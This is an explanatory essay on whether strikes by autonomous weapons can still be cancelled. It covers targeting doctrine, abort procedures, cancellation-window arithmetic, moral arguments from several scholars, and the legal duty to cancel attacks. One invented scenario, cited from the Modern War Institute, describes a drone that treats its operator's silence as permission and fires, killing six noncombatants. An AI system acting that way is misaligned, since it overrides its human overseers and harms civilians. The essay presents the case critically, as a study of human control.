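# Can commanders still cancel a lethal strike once targeting is delegated to autonomous systems?

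## What it means to cancel a strike, and what delegation changes

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces already use several kinds. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross first published in October 2025, includes mines, some loitering munitions (armed drones that circle an area until they dive on a target and explode) and the close-in defences that shoot down incoming missiles. Most of these weapons operate where there are no civilians, and a human operator supervises almost all of them. Armed forces are increasingly interested in using autonomous weapons against more kinds of targets and in more situations.

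One objection to delegating targeting to autonomous systems is that a person who decides to kill can take the decision back until the last moment, whereas a strike left to a machine will run its course. Reversibility is the practical ability to cancel, suspend or divert a strike after someone has decided on it and before it does harm. A commander who has the authority to stop a missile but no way to send it a command lacks this ability.

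A weapon can be classed as autonomous even if a person can override it, so the label does not settle whether a commander can cancel a strike. The 2023 text of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), expressly includes "operator-supervised" weapons, meaning autonomous weapons that a person watches and can override. The ICRC excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target a person has already chosen, as well as software that helps people decide what to attack. Delegation is a looser term that covers leaving the choice of target, the moment of attack, or both to a machine.

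### From order to impact

Consider an air strike on a parked military truck in which people make every decision. US doctrine divides such an engagement into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US manual on joint targeting, sets out who does what in each step.

Identification comes first. Intelligence staff and sensor operators detect something, focus more sensors on it, confirm what it is and fix its position. Stopping is very easy at this stage. The staff can discard the truck as a target or enter it on a no-strike list, and if sensors lose track of it, they will probably have to fix its position again before anyone attacks. If planners chose the truck days earlier, the same steps are used to recheck it, and the mission can then continue, switch to another target or end.

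Operations staff then check the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, estimate the damage to nearby people and objects, and choose a suitable weapon. A commander, or someone the commander has authorized, approves or refuses the engagement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want identification to continue throughout the engagement after the order goes out, in case something changes that could affect the decision. They also note that if one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons, its crew may be able to complete the whole sequence with much less coordination, which leaves fewer people in a position to object.

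The next stage is release, when a missile, bomb or other munition leaves the control of its launcher. For attacks close to friendly troops, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014) makes a trained controller, on the ground or in another aircraft, responsible for clearing the aircrew to fire. The controller must watch for civilians entering the area and always keeps the authority to abort. After the pilot reports starting the attack run, everyone else stays off the radio until the controller gives clearance or aborts, but anyone may call an abort at any time and should if they think it necessary.

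The abort call is the word "abort", spoken three times. Crews can add a code to authenticate it. On arrival, the flight leader reads out a short challenge, such as three letters. The controller looks up the matching reply in a shared document and writes it down without transmitting it, so an enemy who overhears the challenge doesn't learn the reply. If the reply is D, the controller later calls "abort delta" three times, and the crew knows the order is genuine.

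Once a munition is in flight, a radio call to the pilot is no longer enough to cancel the strike, because someone has to affect the weapon itself. Whether anyone can depends on how the weapon is guided. Bombs that steer to preset coordinates by satellite and inertial navigation can travel more than ten nautical miles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that nobody may be able to redirect them after release. Laser-guided weapons home on light reflected from a spot that a person keeps on the target. Most of them need that spot until impact, so whoever holds the laser can steer the weapon towards empty ground by moving the spot. The laser can be held by the aircraft that fired, a second aircraft or a team on the ground.

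Switching the laser off is a poorer way to stop a strike, since a weapon that loses the laser spot may fly unpredictably. This helps explain why the attack briefing can include a "post-launch abort" entry, which gives a point, or a direction and distance, to which the weapon should go and the circumstances in which to send it there. Before the attack, someone chooses where a cancelled missile will land, and the crew reads the entry back.

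Impact closes the matter for that munition. Assessment afterwards can only prevent the next attack.

### Why someone would want to stop

People call off strikes for different reasons, and a weapon that copes with one of them may be useless for another.

The simplest reason to cancel a strike is that new facts have emerged. If a child walks up to the truck, the truck is as lawful a target as it was a minute earlier, but the attackers should now expect the strike to do more harm. New facts also include the discovery that the truck is an ambulance, misidentified from a poor image, even though only the attackers' knowledge has changed.

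A target's legal status can change with its conduct, condition or use. Soldiers who surrender or are left defenceless by wounds become protected, and the ICRC points out that this can happen within seconds. A civilian lorry that an army borrows to carry troops is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. Such changes are often hard to recognise. States disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or a request to talk, and a soldier putting down a rifle can look to a sensor much like one about to raise it to fire.

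A commander can change her mind about striking a lawful target even when nothing at the scene has changed. The truck is where it was, the driver is still an enemy soldier, and no child is near, but she decides that she does not want him dead. The law of war requires her to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful, but it allows her to go on with this one. Designers could in principle program a weapon to break off when it detects a child or raised hands, although it might do so badly. A camera cannot detect that the commander has changed her mind, so she has to get a message through to stop the strike.

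### Consent, veto and the unknown target

Under consent, an attack happens only if a person approves it, whereas under veto it happens unless a person stops it. If the person does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or a dead radio link, the attack goes ahead only under veto.

Writers on the subject more often speak of loops. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry, distinguishes weapons with a human "in the loop", which do not work without one; "on the loop", where the machine takes some decisions and a person can intervene; and "out of the loop", where the machine selects and engages targets on its own. Its test case is a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its sector and that a commander can switch off. *Warfare* says the off switch does not put a human on the loop, because the gun still does the selecting and engaging, but it concedes that the boundary is one of degree.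 This classification sets aside what matters most for reversibility, which is whether someone can use the off switch fast enough to veto a strike. *Warfare* is pessimistic about that, because it considers a person's ability to monitor and react far below the machine's.

Delegation usually turns consent into veto. If a person chooses the target, the attack waits for that choice. But if the weapon chooses after activation, a person can only watch and interrupt, and if nobody is watching, nobody can stop the attack. An invented scenario in the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway?* shows how easily an interface can hide this change. A drone predicts that a vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and asks its operators to authorise a strike, but it treats silence as permission. With three seconds left for the best shot, the operator is still deliberating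 and has neither approved nor refused. The drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die.

This shift can happen without autonomous machines. In close air support, a controller can clear each attack separately or, under what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call Type 3 control, clear a crew for several attacks within one engagement. The crew then chooses when to attack and may attack again without asking, while the controller monitors and can still abort, which amounts to a veto over the crew's decisions. Some of what critics attribute to autonomy therefore comes from delegating many decisions at once, whether to people or to machines.

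Requiring an operator's consent is not always worth more, either. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, cite a US delegation's observation at the United Nations talks on these weapons that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgement. They distinguish direct control, such as a person's power to override, from indirect control, which is trust in how the system will perform. The 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09 relies on indirect control, through testing and design, but they find one clear instance of direct control in its provision that a weapon should break off or ask for further input if it cannot complete an engagement consistently with its operator's intentions. Asking would restore the operator's consent at the moment of doubt, but only if the weapon can detect the mismatch, and it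 cannot detect a change of mind that the operator has not communicated.

An autonomous weapon differs from other weapons mainly in how little its user knows about each strike. It fires when its sensors detect something that fits a target profile, the set of readings it treats as a target, such as the shape, speed and radar signature of a type of military vehicle. According to the ICRC, the user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC dates the attack from activation, since that is the last point at which a person can judge it, and wants commanders to assess in advance every strike the weapon might make over its whole area and period of operation. Lawyers disagree about whether the attack begins at activation. Either way, a commander who might want to cancel a strike cannot reconsider killing the driver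 of a particular truck before learning that the weapon has selected it.

### How late is too late

The cancellation window is the period in which new information can still lead to a strike being stopped. For a single missile, simple subtraction gives its end:

*latest useful moment for new information = flight time − (steering cut-off + link delay + time to notice + time to decide)*

Flight time runs from release to impact. The steering cut-off is the final stretch of flight, when the missile can no longer turn far enough to miss the target or come down somewhere safe. Link delay is the time the picture takes to reach a person plus the time the command takes to reach the missile. The last two terms depend on the person.

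A hypothetical missile flies for 25 seconds and cannot be steered away from its target in the last 5. Commands take 2 seconds to reach it, and the operator needs 4 seconds to notice a change and 6 to decide. The operator can therefore cancel the strike only in response to changes that occur within 25 − (5 + 2 + 4 + 6) = 8 seconds of release. If a child steps into view at second 8, the command reaches the missile at second 20, just in time. If the child appears at second 9, the command arrives a second too late, even if the operator makes no mistakes. Any change during the remaining 17 seconds comes too late to stop the strike, although the screen shows a missile that someone is still steering.

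Small changes to the invented figures move the answer a good deal. A negative result means that the information has to arrive before release.

| Invented case | Flight | Cut-off | Link | Notice | Decide | Latest useful moment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child appears; steerable missile | 25 s | 5 s | 2 s | 4 s | 6 s | 8 s after release |
| Same missile, fired from closer in | 15 s | 5 s | 2 s | 4 s | 6 s | 2 s before release |
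| Change of heart; steerable missile | 25 s | 5 s | 2 s | 0 s | 6 s | 12 s after release |
| Child appears; bomb that nobody can redirect | 25 s | 25 s | 2 s | 4 s | 6 s | 12 s before release |

A change of heart leaves four more seconds to cancel, because no one has to notice anything first. A surrender would probably leave less time, since an ambiguous gesture takes longer to interpret. The crew cannot cancel the bomb in the last row after releasing it.

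Delegation can lengthen or shorten the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to cancel. A supervisor who first learns of the target when a symbol lights up has to work out what the machine has chosen before noticing anything wrong with it, so noticing takes longer. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* considers whether human control might mean monitoring a weapon until impact with the power to abort, and warns that people are liable to make deadly errors at tasks of that kind. But a missile that could itself recognise a child and turn away would need no link and hardly any time to decide. With the invented figures, it could cancel the strike until nearly second 20, provided it recognised the child.

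### The two claims

The familiar argument is that people who decide on a strike can cancel it until the last moment before it does harm, but that when a strike is delegated, neither the machine nor its users can cancel it. Either claim could be false even if the other is true.

People cannot always cancel a strike, because nobody can call back a bomb that flies to fixed coordinates. A weaker claim is worth testing, that people usually have time to cancel and do so when they have reason to. Evidence against it would include operations in which a reason to cancel arrived in time but the strike went ahead anyway, and experiments in which operators with a working abort button pressed it too late.

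The claim that commanders cannot cancel delegated strikes is also false as an absolute. The ICRC acknowledges that users of the supervised defences now in service can cancel or suspend an attack. Stronger evidence against the claim would be a record of operators doing so under combat time pressure, or a weapon that reliably breaks off by itself when the scene changes. But a weapon that turned away from children would refute the claim only for changes at the scene. It might still attack a man with his hands up, and it would certainly attack a driver whom the commander had decided to spare, unless the commander's order to cancel reached it in time.

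## The moral argument for keeping the decision open, and the replies to it

The law of war permits a commander to kill an enemy driver she has taken pity on. Anyone who thinks she should still be able to call off the strike needs a moral argument, and several writers on autonomous weapons have offered one.

### A decision close to the moment of harm

The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell argues in *Banning Autonomous Killing* that a human being must make the final decision to kill "at or very near the time of the lethal impact". Other lawyers had answered that people always take part in a strike because they build and program the weapon. She thinks this overlooks the time between that work and the death. If a programmer finished the targeting code months or years before the operation, she sees no meaningful human involvement in the killing.

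Her reasons are conscience and accountability. She thinks computers may well learn to do what experienced battlefield lawyers do. But a soldier with a legal right to kill still has to judge whether to use it, and she thinks that takes conscience, common sense and intuition, which seem to her impossible to program. Even a perfect copy of a human conscience would not satisfy her. The law punishes killers partly for their state of mind, and a computer has none, so nobody could hold the machine accountable.

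Accountability does not by itself require a late decision. A court could try a general for launching a missile at a city even if nobody could have called the missile back. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022) argues that people who deploy an autonomous weapon, knowing that it may behave unpredictably, choose to impose that risk and cannot deny responsibility for the damage. The demand for a late decision therefore rests mostly on conscience. A person can exercise conscience only about what she knows, and an hour before the strike she may not know who will be near the target.

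O'Connell also applies her argument to intercontinental ballistic missiles, which have no autonomy in choosing targets. People choose the target and the moment of launch, but apparently nobody can abort the missile during the many minutes before it lands. She says her norm might require states to refit such missiles so that someone could. It would also reinforce the ban on landmines. She would allow more automation in defensive systems such as Iron Dome, Israel's rocket interceptor, as long as they operate over the state's own territory or the high seas. She leaves treaty negotiators to settle how close to the strike the decision must be made, which might depend on the target.

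The missile breaks the norm even though a person chose its target, which shows that distance in time and delegation are separate problems. An automatic gun that fires two seconds after a sailor switches it on picks its own target, with almost no gap in time. Explaining what is wrong with the gun, if anything is, requires an argument about the choice of target.

### The freedom not to shoot

George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, once saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire. He admitted that he was a poor shot and unlikely to hit a running man at a hundred yards, but he said he also held back partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot fascists, but a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature".

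Michael Walzer tells Orwell's story in *Just and Unjust Wars*, along with other cases of soldiers who would not shoot. *Programmed to Obey*, by the international lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), puts it at the centre of its case against autonomous weapons. The rules of war allowed Orwell to kill the man, but Walzer thinks such refusals are fundamental to how people understand war, because the soldier recognises that his enemy's life is worth as much as his own.

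Leveringhaus turns this into an argument about the ability to do otherwise. Soldiers have often declined to engage the enemy, even under orders, whereas a weapon with no human in the loop will attack once it has selected a target. Removing people from the point where force is delivered therefore makes it "impossible to revise a decision to kill". He accepts that enemy combatants have no moral claim to be spared, but argues that killing a man can be permissible and still undesirable, especially when he has done nothing except be in the wrong place. In such cases, pity or mercy can be a good reason to hold fire.

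Christof Heyns, who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, worried about the people whom autonomous weapons would target. In passages that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, he observes that people sometimes hold back from using force that the law allows. If armies set autonomous weapons to use all the force the law allows, people whom a soldier would have spared will die. Heyns adds that a machine's victim cannot even try to appeal to his enemy's humanity.

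Shany and Shereshevsky share these concerns but do not rest their argument on pity alone, since soldiers can also feel rage. They think the choice itself has value, even if the soldier acts on a whim he couldn't explain. They argue that the law of war leaves room for this choice because it permits attacks on legitimate targets but never requires them. Machines that attacked every lawful target they found would in effect turn this permission into a requirement. Armies that now use force selectively might then use all the force the law allows, all the time. Shany and Shereshevsky also connect choice with dignity, because it lets the soldier keep some authorship of his own life and lets the person he is targeting believe that his fate is still open.

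Orwell had made a general decision to shoot fascists, and when he met one he declined to apply it, without cancelling anything. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon also makes a general decision, but nobody then decides whether to apply it to a particular target.

Shany and Shereshevsky require less real choice than Leveringhaus does. They want an operator to be able to intervene at some point while the weapon engages its target, so a supervisor with a veto would be enough. They also say that their argument requires only the formal ability to choose. A tired soldier who goes along with whatever a targeting program recommends meets that standard, because the soldier could still have refused. Leveringhaus admits that a supervisor's real chance of overriding a weapon may be vanishingly small, and that there is then less difference between that weapon and an unsupervised one. He is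 right if the purpose of keeping the decision open is to spare people.

### Two caveats and a missing rule

Shany and Shereshevsky attach two caveats to their argument. First, other considerations could override it, particularly if autonomous weapons dramatically outperformed people and considerably reduced suffering, so the argument makes these weapons harder to justify but doesn't rule them out. Leveringhaus says much the same about his own argument and puts the burden of proof on those who want to deploy the weapons. Second, a machine that obeyed the law and also held back in the way people sometimes do would weaken Shany and Shereshevsky's case, although they see few signs that any state plans to build one.

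Their legal conclusions are cautious too. They know of no explicit rule in international humanitarian law that requires human control over each attack, and they find it difficult to say that existing law forbids autonomous weapons. A lawyer could try to fill the gap with the Martens clause, a passage in the Hague Convention of 1907 that appeals to the laws of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. But states might ignore a duty derived from such a general clause. The ICRC made a similar attempt in 2009, when it argued that soldiers should use the least harmful means available even against lawful targets, and key states and commentators largely rejected it. Military lawyers might also use the same approach to stretch the equally general principle of military necessity.

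The two lawyers would prefer a new treaty, but until there is one, they think human rights law offers a firmer basis. The UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, declared in 2019 that the right to life includes a life with dignity, and that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement unless their use has been shown to conform with that right. The lawyers argue that because the law of war does not address human control, human rights law could supply the rule even on the battlefield. They concede that the committee raised questions without answering them and that states may not agree. They would require a state reviewing a new weapon to show that better compliance with the law makes up for what is lost by removing the human choice.

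### Mortars, mines and the decision to deploy

If the argument ruled out all killing at a distance, we would learn little from it about autonomy, a difficulty Leveringhaus raises himself. A mortar crew fires at enemy positions without knowing whom the shell will kill. NATO pilots over Kosovo released their bombs on coordinates from 15,000 feet and never saw their targets. Another critic, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, adds the soldier who fires a rocket at a target fifty miles away. Like the mortar crew and the pilots, this soldier would not have noticed the trousers.

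Leveringhaus replies that the pilot still has to decide whether to push the button. That is true, but a commander also has to decide whether to activate an autonomous weapon. The two cases differ in how long the weapon runs after the last human decision and in how much the person knew when making it. A mortar crew fires at positions it believes the enemy occupies now, and the shell lands soon afterwards. A soldier who lays a mine does not know who will step on it or in which year. A loitering munition falls between the two, and is closer to the mine the longer it flies and the wider the area it searches.

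So the argument does cover mines, and artillery a little. That seems acceptable, and the argument's defenders agree. O'Connell welcomes the implication for mines, and Leveringhaus grants that many established weapons are more troubling than people assume. He also likens autonomous weapons to unexploded munitions. He has found no satisfactory explanation of how, when the war ends, an operator would regain control of an armed submarine hunting in an undisclosed part of the ocean.

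Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that soldiers may kill one another because each side has, in effect, given up a right not to be targeted and gained permission to kill in return. But people can give up such a right only to someone who can bear duties, which includes being able to weigh whether to use a right at another person's expense. Their example is a landlord who could evict a tenant for unpaid rent but waits because the tenant has fallen seriously ill. A machine cannot weigh anything in this sense, so an officer cannot hand it his permission to kill, any more than an executive can hand a business negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter.

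Rifles pass this test because the soldier does the targeting. Long-range missiles pass too, because the submarine officer who fires one makes the decision himself and can feel the weight of it. Passing doesn't depend on whether a strike can be cancelled, since nobody can recall the missile. Mines apparently pass as well, since Skerker and colleagues grant that a machine too crude to apply the rules of war is merely a tool of whoever uses it. If they have found a real wrong in sophisticated autonomous weapons, adding a stop button might not remove it, because the machine would still do the targeting.

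Heller's objection is simpler. He argues that an autonomous weapon makes no decisions and only executes targeting rules that people gave it. When it kills, the people who chose those rules have therefore decided to kill, though they were free to refrain.

Commanders could call off the whole operation, but that did not let them spare one person in it. Suppose a commander plans to send a loitering munition to hunt military trucks along a road for two hours. She can spare every driver by not launching it, but if she launches it without a communications link, she cannot spare any driver it finds, even one who is asleep with his bare feet on the dashboard. Similarly, when Orwell decided to go to Spain and shoot fascists, he had not yet seen the man holding up his trousers, so he had not decided whether to shoot him.

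A link to the weapon would restore some of this to the commander. With only a recall signal, she could end the hunt after the first truck because she no longer had the will to continue it. To spare the sleeping driver in particular, she would also need an image of him before the weapon dived.

The commander also loses an independent judgment that no link to her can replace. The person who holds back in these stories is usually a soldier at the far end of the chain of command, who did not plan the operation and sees it fresh. If a machine takes his place, the only people who can still call off the strike are those who have already decided to go ahead.

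### Mercy, cruelty and programmed restraint

Heller accepts that soldiers sometimes spare their enemies, but he thinks that mercy counts for little beside what anger and stress make people do. Compassion cannot prevent mistakes, and he cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. On deliberate killing, he cites a monitoring project that listed twenty conflict locations where more than a thousand civilians a year were being killed intentionally. A machine with a fixed rule against attacking anyone it identified as a civilian would at least not carry out an order to massacre civilians. He considers mercy towards combatants rare, because nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill in combat when the law entitles them to.

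That last figure is weak evidence of how often people hold back, because it rests on Vietnam War statistics about the share of soldiers who shot at the enemy. A man who fired in fifty engagements and let one enemy walk away is counted among the 90 per cent who fired. Records of called-off strikes are better evidence because they concern occasions when people had someone in their sights.

Heller is more persuasive about the harm mercy can do. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers spotted a German who was enjoying the spring weather and had forgotten that he was exposed. They talked it over and scared him away. Their sergeant was displeased, because the German could now tell his comrades where the British trenches were. A spared soldier may also go on to kill, and if enough soldiers refused to fire, their side would lose, which would be a disaster if it were resisting aggression.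 Leveringhaus, whom Heller quotes, agrees that mercy can be out of place, for instance towards a militia about to commit genocide.

But this comparison between human soldiers and machines is a poor guide to whether a person should be able to stop a machine. A cruel supervisor with only a veto cannot use it to kill anyone, and at worst he fails to spare someone. A frightened supervisor can do damage by stopping an attack that should have gone ahead, or by shutting down a ship's defences against an incoming missile. Cruelty is therefore not a reason to remove the veto, though panic might be if it often led people to cancel strikes wrongly.

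Designers might instead program a weapon to spare sleeping soldiers, half-dressed ones and anyone running away unarmed. This would save some of the lives that Heyns worried about. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that it would weaken their point about permissive law, but they doubt that it would restore choice, because someone would have programmed each act of restraint in advance.

Suppose an autonomous weapon spared one lawful target in ten at random. Each target would have some hope, and nobody could know his fate beforehand. Few people who object to autonomous weapons would be content with this, though they would accept a soldier who spares people on a whim. Presumably they want a person to do the sparing, and not just an open future for the target. Skerker and colleagues take this view explicitly, arguing that a machine could mimic morally appropriate conduct perfectly and still wrong its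 targets, because what matters is the soldier's capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not he exercises it.

Nor would programmed restraint help a commander who relents for a reason that the designers did not foresee.

### The case for not looking back

Anyone who wants the decision kept open assumes that people's later decisions will not, on the whole, be worse than their earlier ones. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2021) disputes this in *Fire and Forget*, replying directly to O'Connell. He distinguishes revisiting a decision to kill from reversing it, and he thinks that in many situations a person should do neither. He wants morality to control the outcome and cares much less whether a human controls it.

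An invented case shows the strength of his view. A military staff spends three days deciding whether to strike a militia leader who is about to order a massacre of villagers. The planners weigh the lives of the leader and his guards against those of the villagers, and they know that whoever watches him at the end will pity him. Ten seconds before impact, the operator sees him pour tea for one of his guards. She has learned nothing that bears on the decision. If she calls off the strike, she gives weight only to the people she can see on her screen and leaves out the villagers.

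MacIntosh would say that the planners took her compassion into account when they decided, so it gives her no reason to reopen the question. People can rightly stick to a plan if they judged in advance that they would see less clearly in the confusion of battle. If they want to learn from the strike, they can study the film and talk to witnesses afterwards, when squeamishness can no longer stop them from doing what was morally required.

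In that case the operator needs resolve, not a weapon that is beyond recall. The same applies to one of his own examples, the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which people long defended by saying that it saved more lives than it took. He does not vouch for that defence as history. But he assumes that the planes could have been recalled, and says that if the defence is right, nobody should have radioed them to turn back.

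In other cases MacIntosh accepts the loss of recall as worthwhile. Nobody can stop a bullet just before it hits and reconsider, and a radio link that lets a commander recall a weapon might also let an enemy take control of the weapon. He comes close to welcoming the loss when several operators each launch a drone at the same person, as in a firing squad. If they could all see whose drone was going to kill the target, each might pull back in turn, leaving the target alive.

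MacIntosh calls the inability to recall a weapon its great virtue only when the purpose is deterrence. A doomsday machine would retaliate against an attack regardless of what anyone wanted by then, and it deters because nobody can lose their nerve and call off the retaliation. He suggests that people may sometimes be right to arrange for a machine to do what they could not rationally or morally do themselves.

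He also makes large concessions. If the facts differ from what the commander believed, or if the strike will cause far more horror than she predicted, she may have a duty to abort. When an action might teach people something new about right and wrong, he would either keep it recallable or have the machine learn and abort by itself. Someone who uses a slow weapon that cannot be recalled may even have a duty to warn the target, if a signal can arrive before the weapon does. He objects to landmines because armies lay them without any plan for switching them off.

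These concessions undo much of the case for weapons that nobody can recall. An engineer cannot build a link that carries the news of a child in the courtyard but blocks the operator's pity for the man beside her. Whoever wants to be able to act on new facts must put up with some weakness. Since MacIntosh judges actions by the good they can be expected to do, one can put the question in his terms. The ability to cancel is worth keeping when

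*good stops × harm avoided > bad stops × good lost + cost of the link*

where the cost includes delay, the risk of hacking and any loss of deterrence. Suppose that out of a hundred strikes, operators rightly stop four and each time spare five bystanders, which makes twenty lives. They wrongly stop six. In four of those cases they strike again the next day and nothing is lost, while the other two delays cost three lives each, which makes six. The link is then worth having unless it costs more than fourteen lives in some other way. These figures are invented, and others would reverse the result. But an army can often repeat a strike that it cancelled by mistake, and it cannot undo a killing.

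Deterrence seldom affects whether a strike should be cancellable on an ordinary battlefield, where a weapon sent after trucks is meant to destroy them. It matters most for nuclear missiles, where MacIntosh and O'Connell disagree. A missile that someone can abort makes a weaker threat, and an enemy might forge the abort signal. But a missile launched on a false alarm was launched because of mistaken facts, and the moral argument for keeping the decision open favors cancelling it if possible. Neither MacIntosh nor O'Connell offers evidence about which danger is greater.

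The best answer to MacIntosh is that nobody weighed the sleeping driver's life when the attack was planned. The staff did weigh the militia leader's life before deciding to strike him, so it makes sense to hold to that decision. In the driver's case, the commander resolved only to attack a type of truck, and any reason to spare this particular man first comes up when the weapon detects him. If she ignores that reason, she is not sticking to an earlier judgement about him, because she never made one.

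MacIntosh could reply that the commander judged the drivers as a group and knew that some of them would be sympathetic. He imagines a region that contains only enemies, none of whom deserves to survive. His argument would hold if a commander could establish that about everyone her weapon might encounter, but she rarely could. His defence works best for a strike on someone whom people have chosen and studied, and it gets weaker as they leave more of the choice to the weapon.

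### Which reasons for stopping each argument protects

Everyone in this dispute can accept new facts as a reason to stop a strike. Deciding late, as O'Connell argues for, gives the people responsible a chance to learn those facts, and MacIntosh thinks such facts can create a duty to abort. Unlike O'Connell, MacIntosh would accept a machine detecting the change and acting on it.

The law of war already requires attackers to cancel a strike if the target is no longer a lawful one, so no appeal to mercy is needed in those cases. Heller leaves surrendering and wounded soldiers out of his discussion of compassion for that reason. The remaining question is whether a person or a program recognises a surrender more reliably, and moral argument cannot settle it.

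These writers disagree about whether a change of heart is a good reason to stop a strike. Leveringhaus and Heyns say it is, because people sometimes ought to show mercy that they do not owe. Shany and Shereshevsky defend it whatever the motive, though a formal chance to refuse is enough for them. O'Connell's appeal to conscience covers it too. MacIntosh rejects it when the planners foresaw the feeling and allowed for it, and Heller thinks it is too rare and has too many drawbacks to settle the question. Skerker and colleagues do not directly defend any reason for stopping, since they ask who may do the targeting, not whether anyone can call it off.

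Even those who defend the chance to show mercy mostly defend it only until the weapon is fired. Leveringhaus wants a person involved at the point of release, and is satisfied if a pilot could have chosen not to fire. Only O'Connell, who proposes refitting intercontinental missiles, asks that someone still be able to stop a missile in flight if the commander relents.

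## What the law of war requires

The law lets a commander choose whether to cancel an attack if she has simply changed her mind. But if she learns something new about the target or the people near it, Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, may require her to cancel or suspend the attack. Lawyers disagree about what this duty means for a weapon that nobody can call back.

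### The duty to cancel

Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it "becomes apparent" that the objective is not a military one or has special protection, as a hospital does. The same applies if the attackers should now expect harm to civilians or their property that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. A child walking up to a truck does not automatically trigger the duty, because the attackers have to weigh the risk to her against the military advantage of destroying the truck.

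The military advantage expected from a strike can also change. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) compares two attacks on the same command post, each likely to kill five civilians. The military advantage is greater if the attack comes early in the war than if it comes when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. An attack could therefore become unlawful while it is under way because an enemy army has collapsed a hundred miles from the target. The weapon's camera would not detect the collapse, so someone would have to get a message to the weapon.

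Article 57(2)(a)(i) of the treaty places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but Article 57(2)(b) does not specify to whom the reason for cancelling an attack must become apparent. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) says that because the planners' observations might have been partly wrong or out of date, the drafters dealt separately with people who launch attacks. This suggests that the duty to cancel covers whoever is carrying out the attack, including an operator who watches a loitering munition's video feed.

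The duty to cancel is less clear if the camera records an ambulance while nobody is watching. If a fact becomes apparent only when a person notices it, an army could avoid the duty by not looking. The ICRC narrows this loophole by requiring attackers to keep collecting and analysing information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack.

The word "apparent" also leaves open how sure the attackers must be. According to Sari's comparison of state standards, Norway's military manual allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Suppose a crew fires at a truck that it is 80 per cent sure is military, and a new report lowers this to 45 per cent. Under the Norwegian standard the crew could no longer begin the attack, but it is not yet apparent that the truck is civilian. Read literally, Article 57(2)(b)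 might let the crew finish an attack that it could not start, though a crew with a working abort button would find that hard to defend.

The treaty also sets no deadline for cancelling a strike, an issue that arose after a NATO missile hit a train on the Grdelica bridge in Serbia in 1999. Schmitt and Thurnher note that people operating a weapon can sometimes judge whether a strike is lawful up to the moment of impact.

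The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are not parties to the Protocol, but customary law still binds them. Customary law consists of rules that states follow because they accept them as law, and Schmitt and Thurnher agree that it includes the precautions in Article 57. The ICRC words the customary duty to cancel a little differently in Rule 19 of its study of customary law, which requires each party to a conflict to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack.

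The two wordings can lead to different results for a missile that can no longer be recalled. Taken literally, the treaty requires a cancellation that nobody can carry out. Rule 19 requires only what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. Cancelling is no longer practicable at that point, so the attacker seems to have complied. But a missile with a recall signal may have been a practicable choice when the attacker selected the weapon.

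### Giving up the ability to cancel

On a permissive reading, the duty to cancel an attack binds only people who still can. Armed forces drop bombs that nobody can redirect, and if that is lawful, its legality must depend on the precautions they took before release. A weapon that searches for its own targets and cannot be recalled would be lawful on the same terms. On a strict reading, attackers may not disable their own ability to cancel, since otherwise they could escape the duty by building weapons without a radio link.

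Schmitt and Thurnher, both then at the US Naval War College, come close to the permissive reading. They hold that every precaution in Article 57 applies in full to autonomous weapons, but think people can exercise the necessary judgement in advance. Someone decides how much civilian harm is acceptable for each type of target and how much doubt should prevent an attack, then programs those limits into the weapon. They suggest that a limit of one civilian would generally be reasonable when attacking a tank in intense fighting. If an attack would exceed the limit, the weapon breaks off or refers the decision to an operator. The decisive moment is when a commander orders the weapon into action, and the legal test is whether that order was reasonable. They warn that launch will probably be the last chance to exercise judgement for weapons that operate underwater or under heavy jamming.

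Schmitt and Thurnher argue that the more time has passed since anyone last programmed an autonomous weapon, the greater the risk of results that its commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable it generally is to use it. For example, if the programmers relied on a study of when villagers use a road, the villagers may have changed their habits by the time the weapon strikes. They also stress the duty to choose the weapon that will do civilians the least harm without sacrificing military advantage. An attacker may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would do less harm to civilians, be just as likely to succeed and pose no significant risk to its operator.

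This duty can require a recall signal, though it does not mention one. Suppose an army has two versions of a loitering munition, and only one has a video link that would let operators stop some strikes on civilians. If the linked version destroys as many trucks as the other without exposing anyone to extra danger, the army must use it. If enemy jamming would make half of the linked munitions useless, the army could argue that using them would sacrifice too much military advantage.

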